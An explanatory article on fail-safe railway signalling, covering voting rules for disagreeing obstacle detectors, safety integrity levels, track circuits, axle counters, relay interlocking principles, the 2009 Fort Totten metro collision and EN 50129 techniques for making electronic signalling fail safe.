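# Falling back to a safe state when sensors disagree, from railway signalling to neural networks

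## What a safe state is and what it means for sensors to disagree

A fail-safe system is one that enters a safe condition, or stays in it, when part of the system fails. In railway signalling, a classic example, the normal response to broken equipment or contradictory information is to withhold permission to move, so trains stop and wait until somebody resolves the problem. The same problem arises with a new kind of equipment, the neural networks in driverless trains and cars. Engineers train these networks on example images to recognise people, vehicles and free track in new ones.

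*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes a design for a driverless freight train with two obstacle detectors. Each has its own camera and computer, and both cover the same stretch of track. If one reports a clear track and the other an obstacle, nobody is on board to check. A voter, the component that compares the two reports, passes on "obstacle present" as soon as either detector reports one. The train then brakes, even if the track is clear.

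Standstill is this train's safe state. EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, and the Dutch edition from NEN (2018) defines a safe state as a "condition which continues to preserve safety". The word "continues" matters. A safe state is a condition that the system can enter and also hold, with the hazard under acceptable control for as long as it lasts. A stationary train meets that test nearly everywhere, because its brakes can keep it where it is while people find out what went wrong. (A train on fire in a tunnel is one exception.)

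A report of a clear track is a permissive output because it allows movement. A report of an obstacle is a restrictive output, as is anything else that forbids or limits movement, such as a lower speed limit. Railway engineers classify failures by the same distinction. If a fallen tree lies across the rails, the detector that reports a clear track has had a wrong-side failure, which leaves the system wrongly permissive, like a signal that shows green when it should show red. If there is only a shadow, the detector that reports an obstacle has had a right-side failure, which delays the train but causes no collision. In obstacle detection, missing a real obstacle is usually called a false negative, and reporting one that isn't there is called a false positive.

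### Four causes of disagreement

The voter receives the same two reports whether or not the tree is there, and regardless of what produced them. The possible causes require quite different repairs.

A sensor or the electronics behind it may be faulty. A camera image may freeze, a connector may work loose, or a power supply may dip for a few milliseconds. Some of these faults pass on their own, and others stay until a technician replaces the part.

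Sensors can also disagree when they are working properly. Two rangefinders aimed at the same buffer stop might read 402 metres and 398 metres without either being faulty. EN 50129 defines an error as any discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the true one. A faulty item can cause an error, but an error does not imply a fault. Anyone who compares measured quantities therefore has to choose a tolerance. A tolerance that is too tight stops the train for ordinary noise, while one that is too wide lets a sensor drift a long way before the comparison detects it. With yes-or-no detectors, the tolerance is implicit in the detection threshold, and a barely detectable object can fall just above the threshold in one channel and just below it in the other.

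Two channels can disagree even when both are correct, because they observed different things. A mast may block one camera's view but not the other's, or the two images may come from slightly different moments. At 120 km/h, the highest speed that Gleirscher and colleagues consider, a train covers about 3.3 metres in a tenth of a second, and a person can step onto the track between one exposure and the next. Engineers can fix this kind of disagreement by aligning the clocks and fields of view better, but not by replacing the sensor.

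The last cause is a wrong interpretation of good data. The camera delivers a sharp image with a person plainly in it, but the software classifies the scene as free track, or detects the person but places them on the neighbouring track. Gleirscher and colleagues distinguish the sensor, which delivers the image, from what they call the perceptor, which turns the image into a result such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle", and they analyse the faults of each separately. This distinction is useful because a self-test of the camera cannot reveal a perceptor's mistake.

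### Comparing and voting

If two channels give opposite reports about the same track at the same moment, at least one report is wrong, but comparing them does not show which. For example, if only the second channel reports a tree, the first may have missed it or the second may have reported one that isn't there, and both explanations fit the evidence equally well.

A fail-safe controller does not need to know which of two disagreeing channels is at fault, because braking is an acceptable response either way. With a third channel, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably at fault. But if the same flaw makes two channels wrong, they outvote the correct one. If all the channels make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to detect.

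Engineers write voting rules as "N out of M", or NooM. Here 2oo3 means a permissive output needs two consistent results from three channels, and the output is otherwise restrictive. All four rules in the table follow the channels when they are unanimous, so the table shows only split votes and how many mistakes it takes to defeat each rule.

| Rule | One channel reports an obstacle, the rest report clear | Two channels report an obstacle, one reports clear | Missed obstacles needed for a wrong-side failure | False alarms needed to stop the train |
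| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo2 | permissive | (only two channels) | 1 | 2 |
| 2oo2 | restrictive | (only two channels) | 2 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | permissive | restrictive | 2 | 2 |
| 3oo3 | restrictive | restrictive | 3 | 1 |

The voter in the opening case follows the 2oo2 rule. The choice of rule affects how often the system misses a real obstacle. If each channel misses an obstacle with probability *p*, independently of the others, the system misses it with probability 2*p* − *p*² under 1oo2, *p*² under 2oo2, 3*p*² − 2*p*³ under 2oo3 and *p*³ under 3oo3. With a made-up *p* of 1 in 100, these probabilities are about 2 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 3 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, respectively.

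The ranking reverses for false alarms. If each channel also raises a false alarm in one of every 100 comparisons, again independently, 3oo3 stops the train needlessly in about 3 comparisons out of 100 and 2oo2 in about 2 out of 100, while 2oo3 does so in only about 3 out of 10,000. Going from 2oo2 to 2oo3 therefore makes the system slightly less safe, by a factor of about three, but much less prone to needless stops, so the third channel mostly improves availability. All of these figures assume that the channels fail independently, which may not be true of real channels.

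Authors use this notation in opposite senses, so comparing two designs requires knowing which sense each author has in mind. Gleirscher and colleagues point out the difference before adopting the sense used here. Many engineers, particularly in process plants, instead count the votes needed to shut the plant down. They would call the rule in the opening case, where one report of an obstacle is enough to stop the train, 1oo2. In general, a rule that needs N votes out of M to permit movement needs M − N + 1 votes to stop it, so 3oo3 here is 1oo3 in their convention. Of the rules with three votes, only 2oo3 means the same in both. A note in NEN's edition of EN 50129 swaps the letters and uses "M-out-of-N" for redundancy in which at least *m* of *n* items still function, so it counts working equipment rather than votes.

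Everything so far assumes that the system can stop. An airliner at cruising height has no safe state it can reach in a few seconds, so its flight controls have to keep working after a fault. Engineers call such a system fail-operational. Unlike a fail-safe pair, it has to work out which channel is wrong, exclude it and carry on with the others. A 2oo3 arrangement can do this once, because the two remaining channels can still agree on a permissive output. This ability prevents delays on a railway and may save the lives of everyone on board an aircraft.

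### Random, systematic and common-cause faults

The kind of fault determines how far engineers can trust agreement between channels. A random fault is a hardware fault that arises at an unpredictable time, such as a cracked solder joint or a failed transistor, though engineers can estimate its rate if enough components are in service. A systematic fault is present from the start, or from the day somebody introduced it, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. NEN's definition covers inherent faults in specification, design, construction, installation, operation or maintenance, and for a neural network the list should also include faults from training.

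Comparing channels works well against random faults, since two separate circuit boards are unlikely to break in the same way within the same second. It gives almost no protection against systematic faults if the channels are identical, because two computers running the same faulty program on the same input will agree on the wrong answer.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several channels fail together. The cause can be a systematic fault that the channels share, a shared power supply or the weather. The two detectors in Gleirscher and colleagues' design have separate cameras, processor boards, wiring and power supplies, but fog, snow or a sandstorm can still spoil both images at once. Both detectors might well then report that the track is clear. The design therefore relies on the sensors to detect their own degradation, for instance from a run of identical images without discernible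 shapes, and an alarm from either channel brings the train to an emergency stop.

### Tolerable hazard rates and safety integrity levels

No arrangement of channels brings the chance of a wrong-side failure to zero, so someone has to set an acceptable rate. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest accepted frequency of a hazardous failure, per hour. For the freight train, the hazard is that the detection system signals "no obstacle" when there is one. Gleirscher and colleagues adopt a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour for this hazard, on the grounds that a freight train in a collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train does.

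The safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how strong the evidence and protective measures for a safety function must be, with 4 the most demanding. EN 50129 ties each grade to a band of hourly rates. The bands apply to the "tolerable functional failure rate", the share of the THR that designers allot to a single function. If one function accounts for the whole hazard, the two rates are equal. The right-hand column converts the rates into years for one function that runs continuously.

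| SIL | Tolerable rate per hour | Average time between hazardous failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

These periods sound absurdly long until one multiplies by the size of a fleet. A thousand trains running round the clock, each at 10⁻⁷ per hour, would together produce a hazardous failure about every 14 months. (The freight-train target of 10⁻⁷ carries the label SIL 3 in the paper. Read literally, the table puts exactly 10⁻⁷ at the bottom of SIL 2, so the label fits only if the actual rate stays below the target.)

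To earn a SIL, a function must have a low enough failure rate and also meet that grade's conditions on quality management, safety management and technical safety. These conditions are needed because the rates cover only random faults and, according to NEN's text, it is not feasible to quantify systematic failures. Each SIL therefore pairs a failure rate for the hardware with working methods meant to keep design mistakes out. Once a team has followed the methods for its grade, the numerical demonstration can leave out systematic failures. This is a large assumption to base on good working practice, and it is easy to forget when looking at a figure like 10⁻⁹.

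The bands above come from the 2018 edition, which a new edition replaced in May 2026. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version, gives 31 May 2029 as the date by which conflicting national standards must be withdrawn. The contents list of the Slovak version, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026), shows that the new edition still has the SIL table, and BSI's list of significant changes includes none to the annex that contains it.

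### Grades of automation

The importance of the technical fallback also depends on who is on the train. ERA's *Grade of Automation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, defines the grade of automation (GoA) by how staff and system share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train. ertms.be's *Automatic Train Operation* gives short definitions of the main-line grades. At GoA 1 a driver drives, possibly with advice from an on-board system. At GoA 2 the train drives itself, and the driver stays in the cab, able to take back control. At GoA 3 there is no driver, but other staff on board can help when something goes wrong. GoA 4 needs no staff on the train. The scale comes from metros, for which IEC (2025), the international body for electrical standards, uses the same four numbers. UITP's *Automated metros*, a page from the public transport association, adds a GoA 0 for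 trams that a driver operates by sight in street traffic.

By the end of 2020, according to UITP, 48 cities had fully automated (GoA 4) metro lines, with more than 1,350 kilometres of route. These lines have platform screen doors and secured track, so operators can largely neglect the risk of an unexpected obstacle. Main lines have level crossings, fallen trees and trespassers. ERA (2024) lists the main-line operational requirements for GoA 1 and 2 as agreed, but those for GoA 3 and 4 are still in development and included for information only. Rail JU, the EU's rail research partnership, describes GoA 4 as having no staff on board to take control in an emergency or when equipment is only partly working. On an open line, the lookout that a driver used to keep therefore depends on the detectors and their voter.

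## How interlockings prove that a route is clear

Long before they had computers, railways used interlockings to deal with missing and contradictory information. An interlocking is the equipment at a junction or station that keeps a signal at red unless the route beyond it is safe to use. The earliest, from the 1840s, had mechanical locks between levers that stopped a signalman from pulling two that conflicted. Later interlockings apply the same logic with relays, and the newest run it as software on computers that compare their results.

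### One route from request to green signal

Suppose a train is waiting at a red signal outside a junction. A branch leaves the main line beyond the signal at a set of points, the movable rails that Americans call a switch. The signaller requests the route to the branch.

The interlocking first checks for conflicts with routes already in use, such as one for an oncoming train over the same points. If it finds a conflict, the request fails and the signal stays red. Otherwise it checks that no vehicle is standing on the points, commands a motor to move them, and waits for a detector to confirm that they have arrived and locked. It then locks the route against any conflicting request. Every section of track along the route must also read clear before the signal changes. Designs differ in the order of these steps, but all the conditions must hold at the same time.

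US law sets out the conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* (2023). A signal that admits trains to a stretch of track must show its most restrictive indication if a vehicle occupies that stretch, if points in it are out of position, or if the signal's control circuit has lost power. At an automatic interlocking, where approaching trains set their own routes, the circuit must also prove that the signals for conflicting routes are showing stop, not just that they have been commanded to.

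These checks continue after the signal turns green. If a section ahead reads occupied or the points detector loses contact, the signal automatically returns to red. An approaching train may by then be too close to stop, so freeing the points immediately would be dangerous. If the train was within a specified distance when the signal returned to red, approach locking keeps the points locked for a set time, long enough for the train to stop or pass the signal. Once a train passes the signal, route locking holds all the points ahead of the train. US rules require this to take effect within 13 feet (about 4 metres) of the signal. Some installations release the locking section by section as the train clears each one.

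When the equipment cannot prove that a route is clear, a train can still be allowed to proceed slowly, with the driver's eyesight partly replacing that proof. US rules require proof of clear track and correct points for any indication more favourable than "proceed at restricted speed". At restricted speed, the driver must be able to stop within half the distance they can see and must never exceed 20 mph.

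### Track circuits

The classic way to check whether a section of track is clear is to pass a current through it. Insulated joints separate the section's rails from their neighbours. A low-voltage supply connects to both rails at one end, and the coil of a relay, which is an electrically operated switch, connects to both at the other. With no train present, current runs along one rail, through the coil and back along the other. The coil acts as a magnet and lifts a hinged piece of iron, the armature, which closes the contacts that mean "clear".

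When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. Most of the current takes this easier path, called a shunt, so the magnet weakens and the armature drops. A flat battery, a cut wire or a corroded connection also makes the armature drop, because less current reaches the coil. A broken rail usually has the same effect. The Code of Federal Regulations requires this, with some exceptions, such as a break inside a joint where a bonding wire carries the current round the gap.

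An example with invented figures illustrates the margins. Suppose a 1.2-volt supply feeds the rails through a 2-ohm resistor, and the relay coil has a resistance of 4 ohms. When the track is clear and no current leaks between the rails, the coil receives 200 milliamps. An axle that connects the rails with a resistance of 0.06 ohms cuts this to about 9 milliamps, so a relay that needs 100 milliamps to stay up will drop immediately.

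US rules require the relay to drop when a technician connects a resistance of 0.06 ohms across the rails of a dry track. The test is harder to pass on dry track because wet ballast leaks some current between the rails, which helps the relay drop. In very wet conditions, the leakage alone can drop the relay when no train is there, which is a right-side failure.

### Axle counters

An axle counter detects trains without a current in the rails. A sensor beside the rail at each end of the section registers every wheel that disturbs its magnetic field. Each sensor has two coils a short distance apart, and the order in which a wheel passes them gives its direction. An evaluation unit adds one for each axle that enters the section and subtracts one for each that leaves. The unit reports the section clear only when the count is zero and the equipment detects no fault in itself.

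If an axle counter registers all 16 axles of a four-car train entering a section but only 15 leaving, the count stays at one and the section remains occupied after the train has gone. If it registers 15 entering and 16 leaving, the count ends at minus one, which is impossible, so the unit again holds the section occupied. The second case has a weakness, because the count passes through zero while the last axle is still inside. Designers can guard against this by comparing the two coils in each sensor, so that a missed pulse raises a fault immediately.

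After a power cut, a track circuit recovers as soon as current returns because it measures the present state of the rails. An axle counter relies on a stored count, and a vehicle may enter or leave the section uncounted while the power is off. The unit therefore restarts showing the section as occupied, and someone has to reset it, as they do after a miscount.

Resetting an axle counter is the most dangerous operation performed on it, because a reset can set the count to zero while a wagon is still in the section. Railways therefore have procedures for resets. Staff may have to confirm that the track is empty before the section can show as clear. In other designs, the reset takes effect only after a train has gone through slowly, with its driver looking out for vehicles, and the counts in and out have matched.

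### Points detection

Points that have stopped halfway can derail a train, so the interlocking needs proof of where the movable rails are. A rod connects them to a set of contacts, so the reading doesn't depend on the command sent to the motor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these contacts must not show the points as closed if an obstruction holds them open by a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm), or three-eighths in some mechanisms. Technicians must also do an obstruction test on the lock at least once a month.

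Railways call the two positions "normal" and "reverse", and each has its own contact. For the junction above, with the main line as the normal position, the two contacts can give four readings.

| "Normal" contact | "Reverse" contact | Likely explanation | Effect on the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| closed | open | points set for the main line | may clear for the main line |
| open | closed | points set for the branch | may clear for the branch |
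| open | open | points moving or obstructed, wire broken, power lost | stays at red |
| closed | closed | wires touching, or a contact stuck | stays at red |

The last row is a contradiction, since points cannot lie both ways. The interlocking does not have to identify the false reading, because it accepts "reverse" only if the reverse contact is closed and the normal contact is open. A false extra reading therefore removes permission just as a missing one does. If the contradiction appears after the signal has turned green, the signal returns to red.

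### Relays, double switching and positive proof

This works only if relays drop when their current stops. An ordinary relay uses a spring to pull the armature back, but springs can break, and a spark can weld metal contacts together. In a traditional signalling relay, the armature falls under its own weight. Makers also use contact materials that resist welding, such as carbon against silver. US rules still require railways to test most safety relays at least every four years, and some types every year or two.

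Engineers arrange the circuits so that every permissive state requires an energized relay. In a simple relay interlocking, the wire that turns the signal green runs through one contact for each track section, one for each set of points and one for each conflicting route. A single open contact breaks the circuit. The Code of Federal Regulations calls this the closed circuit principle and requires it for all control circuits that affect the safety of trains. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) gives a broader version, which requires the system to verify every condition for a permissive state before granting it and to keep verifying them for as long as the state lasts.

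Permission to move therefore needs continuous positive proof, and any loss of energy or information removes it. The absence of a report about a train is never treated as a report that there is no train. (A camera that reports only obstacles offers no such proof, because it is equally silent when it has failed.)

This arrangement protects very well against missing current, but not by itself against current that should not be there, a problem on which signal engineers have spent a lot of effort. One of their measures, which US rules require on exposed wires, is to put the battery at the opposite end of the circuit from the relay. If the two wires touch somewhere in between, the current returns to the battery before reaching the relay, and the relay drops. If the battery were next to the relay and the contacts were at the far end, the same fault would bypass the contacts and hold the relay up.

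Another measure is double switching, also known as double cutting, which puts contacts in both the wire that feeds the relay and the wire that returns the current. If a stray current enters the feed wire beyond the open contact, the return path is open too, so one false feed is unlikely to lift the relay. In December 1988, at Clapham Junction in London, a signal circuit had contacts on the feed side only. A loose wire bypassed them, the signal failed to return to red with a stationary train ahead of it, and 35 people died in the collision that followed. Double switching needs extra wires and contacts, so railways tend to use it selectively.

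### The Fort Totten collision

On 22 June 2009 a Washington metro train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The track circuit for that 738-foot (225-metre) section showed it as clear. When investigators reached the equipment room, the relay was still up, the position that indicates clear track, although both wrecked trains were still on the rails.

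The metro used a more elaborate track circuit than the battery version. According to the NTSB, a transmitter fed a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails at one end of the section. A receiver at the other end energised the relay only if the signal arrived with the right strength and coding, so a random stray current should not have energised it.

The false signal at Fort Totten came from the transmitter's power transistors, which produced unwanted pulses known as parasitic oscillation. These travelled through the metal cooling parts and equipment racks to the receiver's electronics, bypassing the track. Since the pulses appeared only while the transmitter was sending, they had the same timing as the genuine code. The receiver accepted them, so the relay stayed up even though the train's wheels were diverting the real signal. The NTSB tested 15 safety relays, this one and those associated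 with it, and found them all within specification.

The fault had begun five days earlier, on 17 June, when a maintenance crew finished replacing a part that coupled the transmitter to the rails. To get the relay to pick up with the new part, the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent, well within its permitted range. This made the false pulses strong enough to cause the fault. When investigators later tried settings of 30 and 60 percent, the fault disappeared.

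From then on the section failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. Nobody noticed, partly because of another fail-safe feature. The metro controlled its trains by sending them speed limits, but only in sections where it detected a train. A train that received no limit defaulted to a limit of zero and began to slow down. For five days the undetected trains had enough momentum to coast into the next section, where the system detected them again and they sped up.

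On 22 June the train in front, number 214, was following another train closely. Its driver was controlling it by hand and entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45. When the limit dropped to zero, train 214 stopped entirely inside the section. The train behind, number 112, also received a zero limit and stopped. After 39 seconds its limit went back up to 55 mph, and it accelerated automatically towards train 214, which the system no longer detected. The driver of train 112 applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stationary train until it was too late. The same fault had produced a restrictive output for train 214 and a permissive one for train 112, and the restrictive output helped to cause the accident by stopping train 214 where the system could not detect it.

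According to the NTSB, a key requirement of fail-safe design is that the designer foresees every catastrophic way the system can fail, but nobody had foreseen this one. The manufacturer knew that its modules sometimes oscillated but considered this harmless. A 1980 fault analysis for the metro did not cover faults inside the track circuits. By the end of 2009, technicians had tested another 1,482 track circuits and found the same type of oscillation in 82, though the metro judged it strong enough to need correction in only eight. In the terms used earlier, this was a systematic fault in the design of the modules, triggered by a particular power setting.

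There had also been a warning in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains during one evening rush hour. The drivers of the trains behind saw the danger and braked, stopping by their own estimates about 50 and 20 feet short. Stored data later showed that the circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988. After Rosslyn, the metro told its technicians to test track circuits with a shunt in the middle of the section as well as near the end. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 collision had heard of the new procedure. On 17 June, hours after the repair, other technicians had done a routine check near Fort Totten with a single shunt close to the transmitter. The faulty section passed that check but failed when investigators put a shunt in the middle.

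The control centre did receive alarms. But its computers produced about 3,000 a week for sections that wrongly read clear and 5,000 for sections that wrongly read occupied, most of them from the same hundred or so track circuits. The metro classed these alarms as minor, and the software cancelled each one after 60 seconds if nobody responded. If a train disappeared from the data for 30 seconds, the software also removed it from the display, to clear away more than 1,000 imaginary trains a week. Controllers had become used to ignoring alarms, including the one that mattered, partly because right-side failures set off so many.

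### Dirty rails, sequence checks and a second detector

Poor electrical contact between wheel and rail, a much more common problem, can produce the same false reading. Rust causes it on lines with few trains, and in autumn wheels crush fallen leaves into a hard film that insulates the rail. In the worked example above, suppose dirt raises the resistance of the path through the axle from 0.06 to 5 ohms. The coil then receives about 158 milliamps, well above the 100 it needs, so the relay stays up with a train in the section. No component has failed, and a technician who cleans the rail before connecting a test shunt will find nothing wrong.

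Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a track circuit that misses a train because of sand, rust, dirt or grease does not break the rule on train detection, but a railway that knows of such conditions must take adequate measures to protect trains. If a track circuit loses a train for five seconds or less, an automatic interlocking must not allow the train's route to change, and newer power-operated points must not unlock, because the points might otherwise move under the train. This protects a train that briefly loses contact on a patch of rust, but it would not have helped at Fort Totten, where the train stayed undetected until the collision.

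A sequence check covers more, because it uses the fact that a train that has entered a section must leave it at one end or the other, which takes time. After Rosslyn, the metro's engineers wrote a program that assumed a four-car train cannot completely leave one section within three seconds of entering the next. If a section reads clear sooner than that, a train is probably still there but no longer detected. The program could have identified the Fort Totten section on any of the five days before the collision. But it worked only on stored data, and the engineers had recommended running it just once a month. NTSB reports that the metro had no records showing that anyone had run it even that often. The system that set the speed limits had no such check, since it used only current readings, not earlier ones. During the investigation, NTSB urged the metro to analyse the readings as they arrived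 and to raise an alert whenever a train disappeared from them.

The check doesn't work for a train that never registers, because there is no sequence to compare. On a badly rusted branch line, a train can go unregistered for several sections in a row.

A second kind of detector helps in that case. A railway can add axle counters to its track circuits and require both to read clear, which gives it a 2oo2 arrangement whose channels have quite different weaknesses. Rust does not affect an axle counter, and neither would the false signal at Fort Totten, where a correct count would have kept the section occupied. The track circuit can detect a wagon that a careless reset has removed from the count, as well as many broken rails, which an axle counter cannot detect.

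When the track circuit reads clear and the axle counter reads occupied, a train may be standing on rails too rusty for the track circuit to detect it, or the counter may have missed an axle as a train left. In both cases the signal stays red until someone has looked at the track or a train has gone through slowly enough to stop for anything on it.

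## How EN 50129 makes electronic signalling fail safe

A signalling relay fails safe because gravity pulls its armature down when the current stops. A processor has no natural safe direction, because it stores "clear" and "occupied" as patterns of high and low voltage, and a broken transistor can leave a line stuck high as easily as low. The same register may hold an axle count now and the state of a signal a millisecond later, so a stuck bit may do no harm in one instruction and turn a signal green in the next. If the program crashes, its last command may stay on the output, and that command may have allowed a train to proceed.

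A processor can also go wrong without lasting damage. NEN's edition of EN 50129 covers "soft errors", in which an alpha particle, a neutron or electrical noise changes a stored value. The standard lists the ways simple components can fail, but its only entry for the part of a processor that decodes and executes instructions is "no definite failure assumption", so designers have to allow for any wrong behaviour.

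Safety therefore has to come from the design of the system around the processor. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, a system must remain safe after any single random hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. EN 50129 gives three techniques for this, which real equipment usually combines. Inherent fail-safety uses parts that have no credible dangerous failure. Composite fail-safety requires several items to agree before the output becomes permissive. Reactive fail-safety uses a fast check that detects a fault and forces the safe state.

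### Inherent fail-safety

In one common design, a computer lights the green signal for the junction route described earlier by sending a continuous stream of pulses to an output circuit. A transformer in that circuit passes only a changing current, which holds up the relay that lights the green lamp. If the processor freezes, its output stays at a steady voltage, whether high or low, and nothing gets through the transformer. The relay then loses power and drops, without any other component having to detect the fault.

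The technique depends on the claim that dangerous failures, such as a short circuit that bypasses the transformer, cannot credibly happen. NEN's text requires engineers to justify this with a physical explanation, evidence about the component's construction, quality and mounting, tests under adverse conditions, and past experience of relying on it. They may then assume a hazardous failure rate of zero for the component.

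If the reasons for ruling out a failure are wrong, there may be no second safeguard. The receiver at Fort Totten needed a pulsed signal to keep its relay energised, but it accepted pulses from a source that nobody had considered. Even a sound justification can lapse if it relies on conditions that are not kept, such as a particular mounting or a voltage limit. These conditions have to be recorded in the safety case, the document that demonstrates that the system meets its safety requirements, and maintenance staff have to keep to them for as long as the equipment is in use.

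A processor has too many possible failures for this kind of proof. Designers therefore use inherent fail-safety for small parts of a system, such as the circuit that compares the outputs of two computers or the one that cuts off their power.

### Composite fail-safety

With composite fail-safety, at least two computers do the same job. Before the signal can turn green, each computer reads the track sections and points detectors, independently works out whether the route is safe, and sends its answer to a comparator. Under a two-out-of-two (2oo2) rule, the signal turns green only if both answers are permissive. A disagreement keeps it red and reveals a fault. The system must then enforce a safe state, a step engineers call negation.

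The comparator can be a separate circuit, or each computer can run software that checks the other's results. A separate comparator must not become the weak point, so NEN's edition suggests making it inherently fail-safe or testing it from outside.

A comparison detects only faults that affect the data being compared. A damaged memory cell may hold data for a route that nobody requests for weeks, and until someone does, both computers give the same answers. If the other computer develops a matching fault before then, both will give the same wrong answer when the route is requested. EN 50129 therefore requires regular automatic monitoring for dormant faults. For example, the computer can test its memory in the background, or keep a second copy of fixed data with every bit inverted and compare the two.

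The computers must also fail independently, but insulation between two lines on a circuit board may break down, or one computer may send faulty data that corrupts the other. Heat or a power surge may damage both, or both may receive the same wrong information from outside. For the most critical separations, NEN's text recommends reinforced insulation. If the computers share a circuit board, it recommends separate power networks or a ground connection good enough to prevent interference even during a fault. It also recommends a monitor that forces the safe state if the supply voltage leaves its permitted range, because a processor can behave unpredictably when the voltage is too low.

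None of these measures helps if both computers run the same faulty program. Besides careful working methods, EN 50129 therefore requires technical measures, as far as reasonably practicable, to stop a hazardous systematic fault from creating an unacceptable risk. One option is to design the wider system so that an accident remains unlikely even if a supposedly safe subsystem fails dangerously.

### Why detection time matters

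When one of two computers fails, the other can still keep the signal red. But the second could fail too before anyone has dealt with the first, so the safety calculation includes the time it takes to deal with a failure.

Let channel A fail *a* times per hour on average and channel B *b* times. Let Ta be the average time, in hours, from a failure in A until the system has detected it and forced a safe state, and let Tb be the same for B. After each failure of A, the probability that B also fails within that time is about *b* × Ta. Double failures that start with A therefore occur at a rate of *a* × *b* × Ta, and those that start with B at a rate of *a* × *b* × Tb. Adding the two gives:

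**double-failure rate ≈ *a* × *b* × (Ta + Tb)**

This calculation assumes that the failure rates are constant, that the channels fail independently and that a second failure within the window is unlikely. It is slightly pessimistic because it counts every double failure as dangerous, although some would leave the signal red.

NEN's edition calls the combined detection and negation time the "safe down time". If the system finds faults only through periodic tests, a fault goes undetected for half the interval between tests on average. If no means of detecting the fault is planned, the detection time is the whole life of the system.

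Suppose each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and the hazard has a THR of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For simplicity, suppose also that the computers account for the whole hazard and that negation takes no time except in the first row.

| How a fault comes to light | Average time to safe state, each channel | Double failures per hour | Meets 10⁻⁹? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous comparison | 1 second | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | yes |
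| Test every 10 hours | 5 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | just |
| Test every 24 hours | 12 hours | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | no |
| Yearly inspection | 4,380 hours | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | no |

The hardware is the same in every row. With a yearly inspection, the pair is only about 11 times better than a single computer, which would fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour.

NEN's text gives an example with less reliable channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours. With a safe down time of one hour, the formula gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With 1,000 hours, the formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the text prints 10⁻⁵ and states that the approximation no longer holds for a down time that long.

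EN 50129 also offers an older German rule, which sets the longest permitted safe down time from the failure rates alone. For a 2oo2 system, the limit is 1 ÷ (1,000 × (*a* + *b*)). The computers in the table would have 50 hours, ten times the 5 hours that the formula above allows for the same THR. The standard describes the German rule as typically the more conservative of the two, but for two identical channels this is true only if the target rate is more than a thousandth of one channel's failure rate, and here it is a ten-thousandth.

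Switching the equipment off also stops the tests. NEN recommends that an interruption last no more than 400 times the permitted detection time. According to a note, electronic components are 20 times more reliable without power. The 400 is presumably 20 squared, since the formula multiplies the two failure rates. When power returns, the system should run all its tests before returning to service.

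A common cause of failure invalidates this calculation. Suppose one in every 100 failures of a computer in the table comes from something that affects both computers at once, such as a surge on a shared supply. Those double failures alone would occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the THR and nearly two million times the figure in the first row. A faster comparison would not help, because there is no interval between the two failures and the computers may never disagree. Even if only one failure in 10,000 were shared, double failures from that cause would equal the THR.

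The formula is therefore valid only if common-cause failures are negligible, and NEN's edition requires engineers to justify that assumption each time they use the formula. They must also show by analysis that a dangerous multiple fault could arise only from separate random faults. The section on dissimilar redundancy discusses the problem of estimating the fraction of failures that share a cause.

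### Staying in the safe state

Suppose two computers disagree about the junction signal, so it turns red, and a second later they agree again that the route is clear. Their agreement doesn't establish that the signal can safely turn green. The faulty computer may have recovered, or the healthy one may have developed the same fault, and comparing their outputs can't show which happened.

An intermittent fault, such as a loose connector that fails whenever a train shakes the equipment room, causes a similar problem. Each time the fault disappeared, the system would return to service with an unrepaired computer, and each return would create another opportunity for a second fault to occur.

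At SIL 3 and SIL 4, EN 50129 requires a system to stay in the safe state after it detects a first fault, and further faults must not cancel that state. A restrictive safe state may end only in a controlled way, as part of a corrective procedure. In practice, someone has to find out what happened before the signal can return to use, whereas a signal that is red because a train is ahead can clear by itself once the train has gone.

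Under this rule, every fault in a 2oo2 system stops traffic until a technician arrives. With a third computer, only the faulty computer has to stay in the safe state, and the other two can continue.

Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail developed with two manufacturers in the 1980s, is older than EN 50129 but uses what the standard calls composite fail-safety. Three processor modules run the same interlocking program on the same data about the local track layout, and each compares its results with those of the other two. If one disagrees, the two that agree can blow a fuse in it, which disconnects it until a technician replaces it, even if the fault disappears.

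From then on the system runs as 2oo2 and shuts down if the two remaining modules disagree. Disconnecting the faulty module also matters for safety, because if it stayed in the vote and a second module developed a matching fault, the two could outvote the healthy one. Reacting quickly to a fault matters a little more than in a plain 2oo2 system, because three connected modules form three possible pairs and so have about three times the double-failure rate.

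The shutdown also has to reach the signals, which may be kilometres away. The central processors exchange coded messages with up to 63 trackside modules that control equipment such as signals or points. If valid messages stop arriving, a signal module falls back to red. Duplicate links carry the messages, so a single broken cable doesn't interrupt them.

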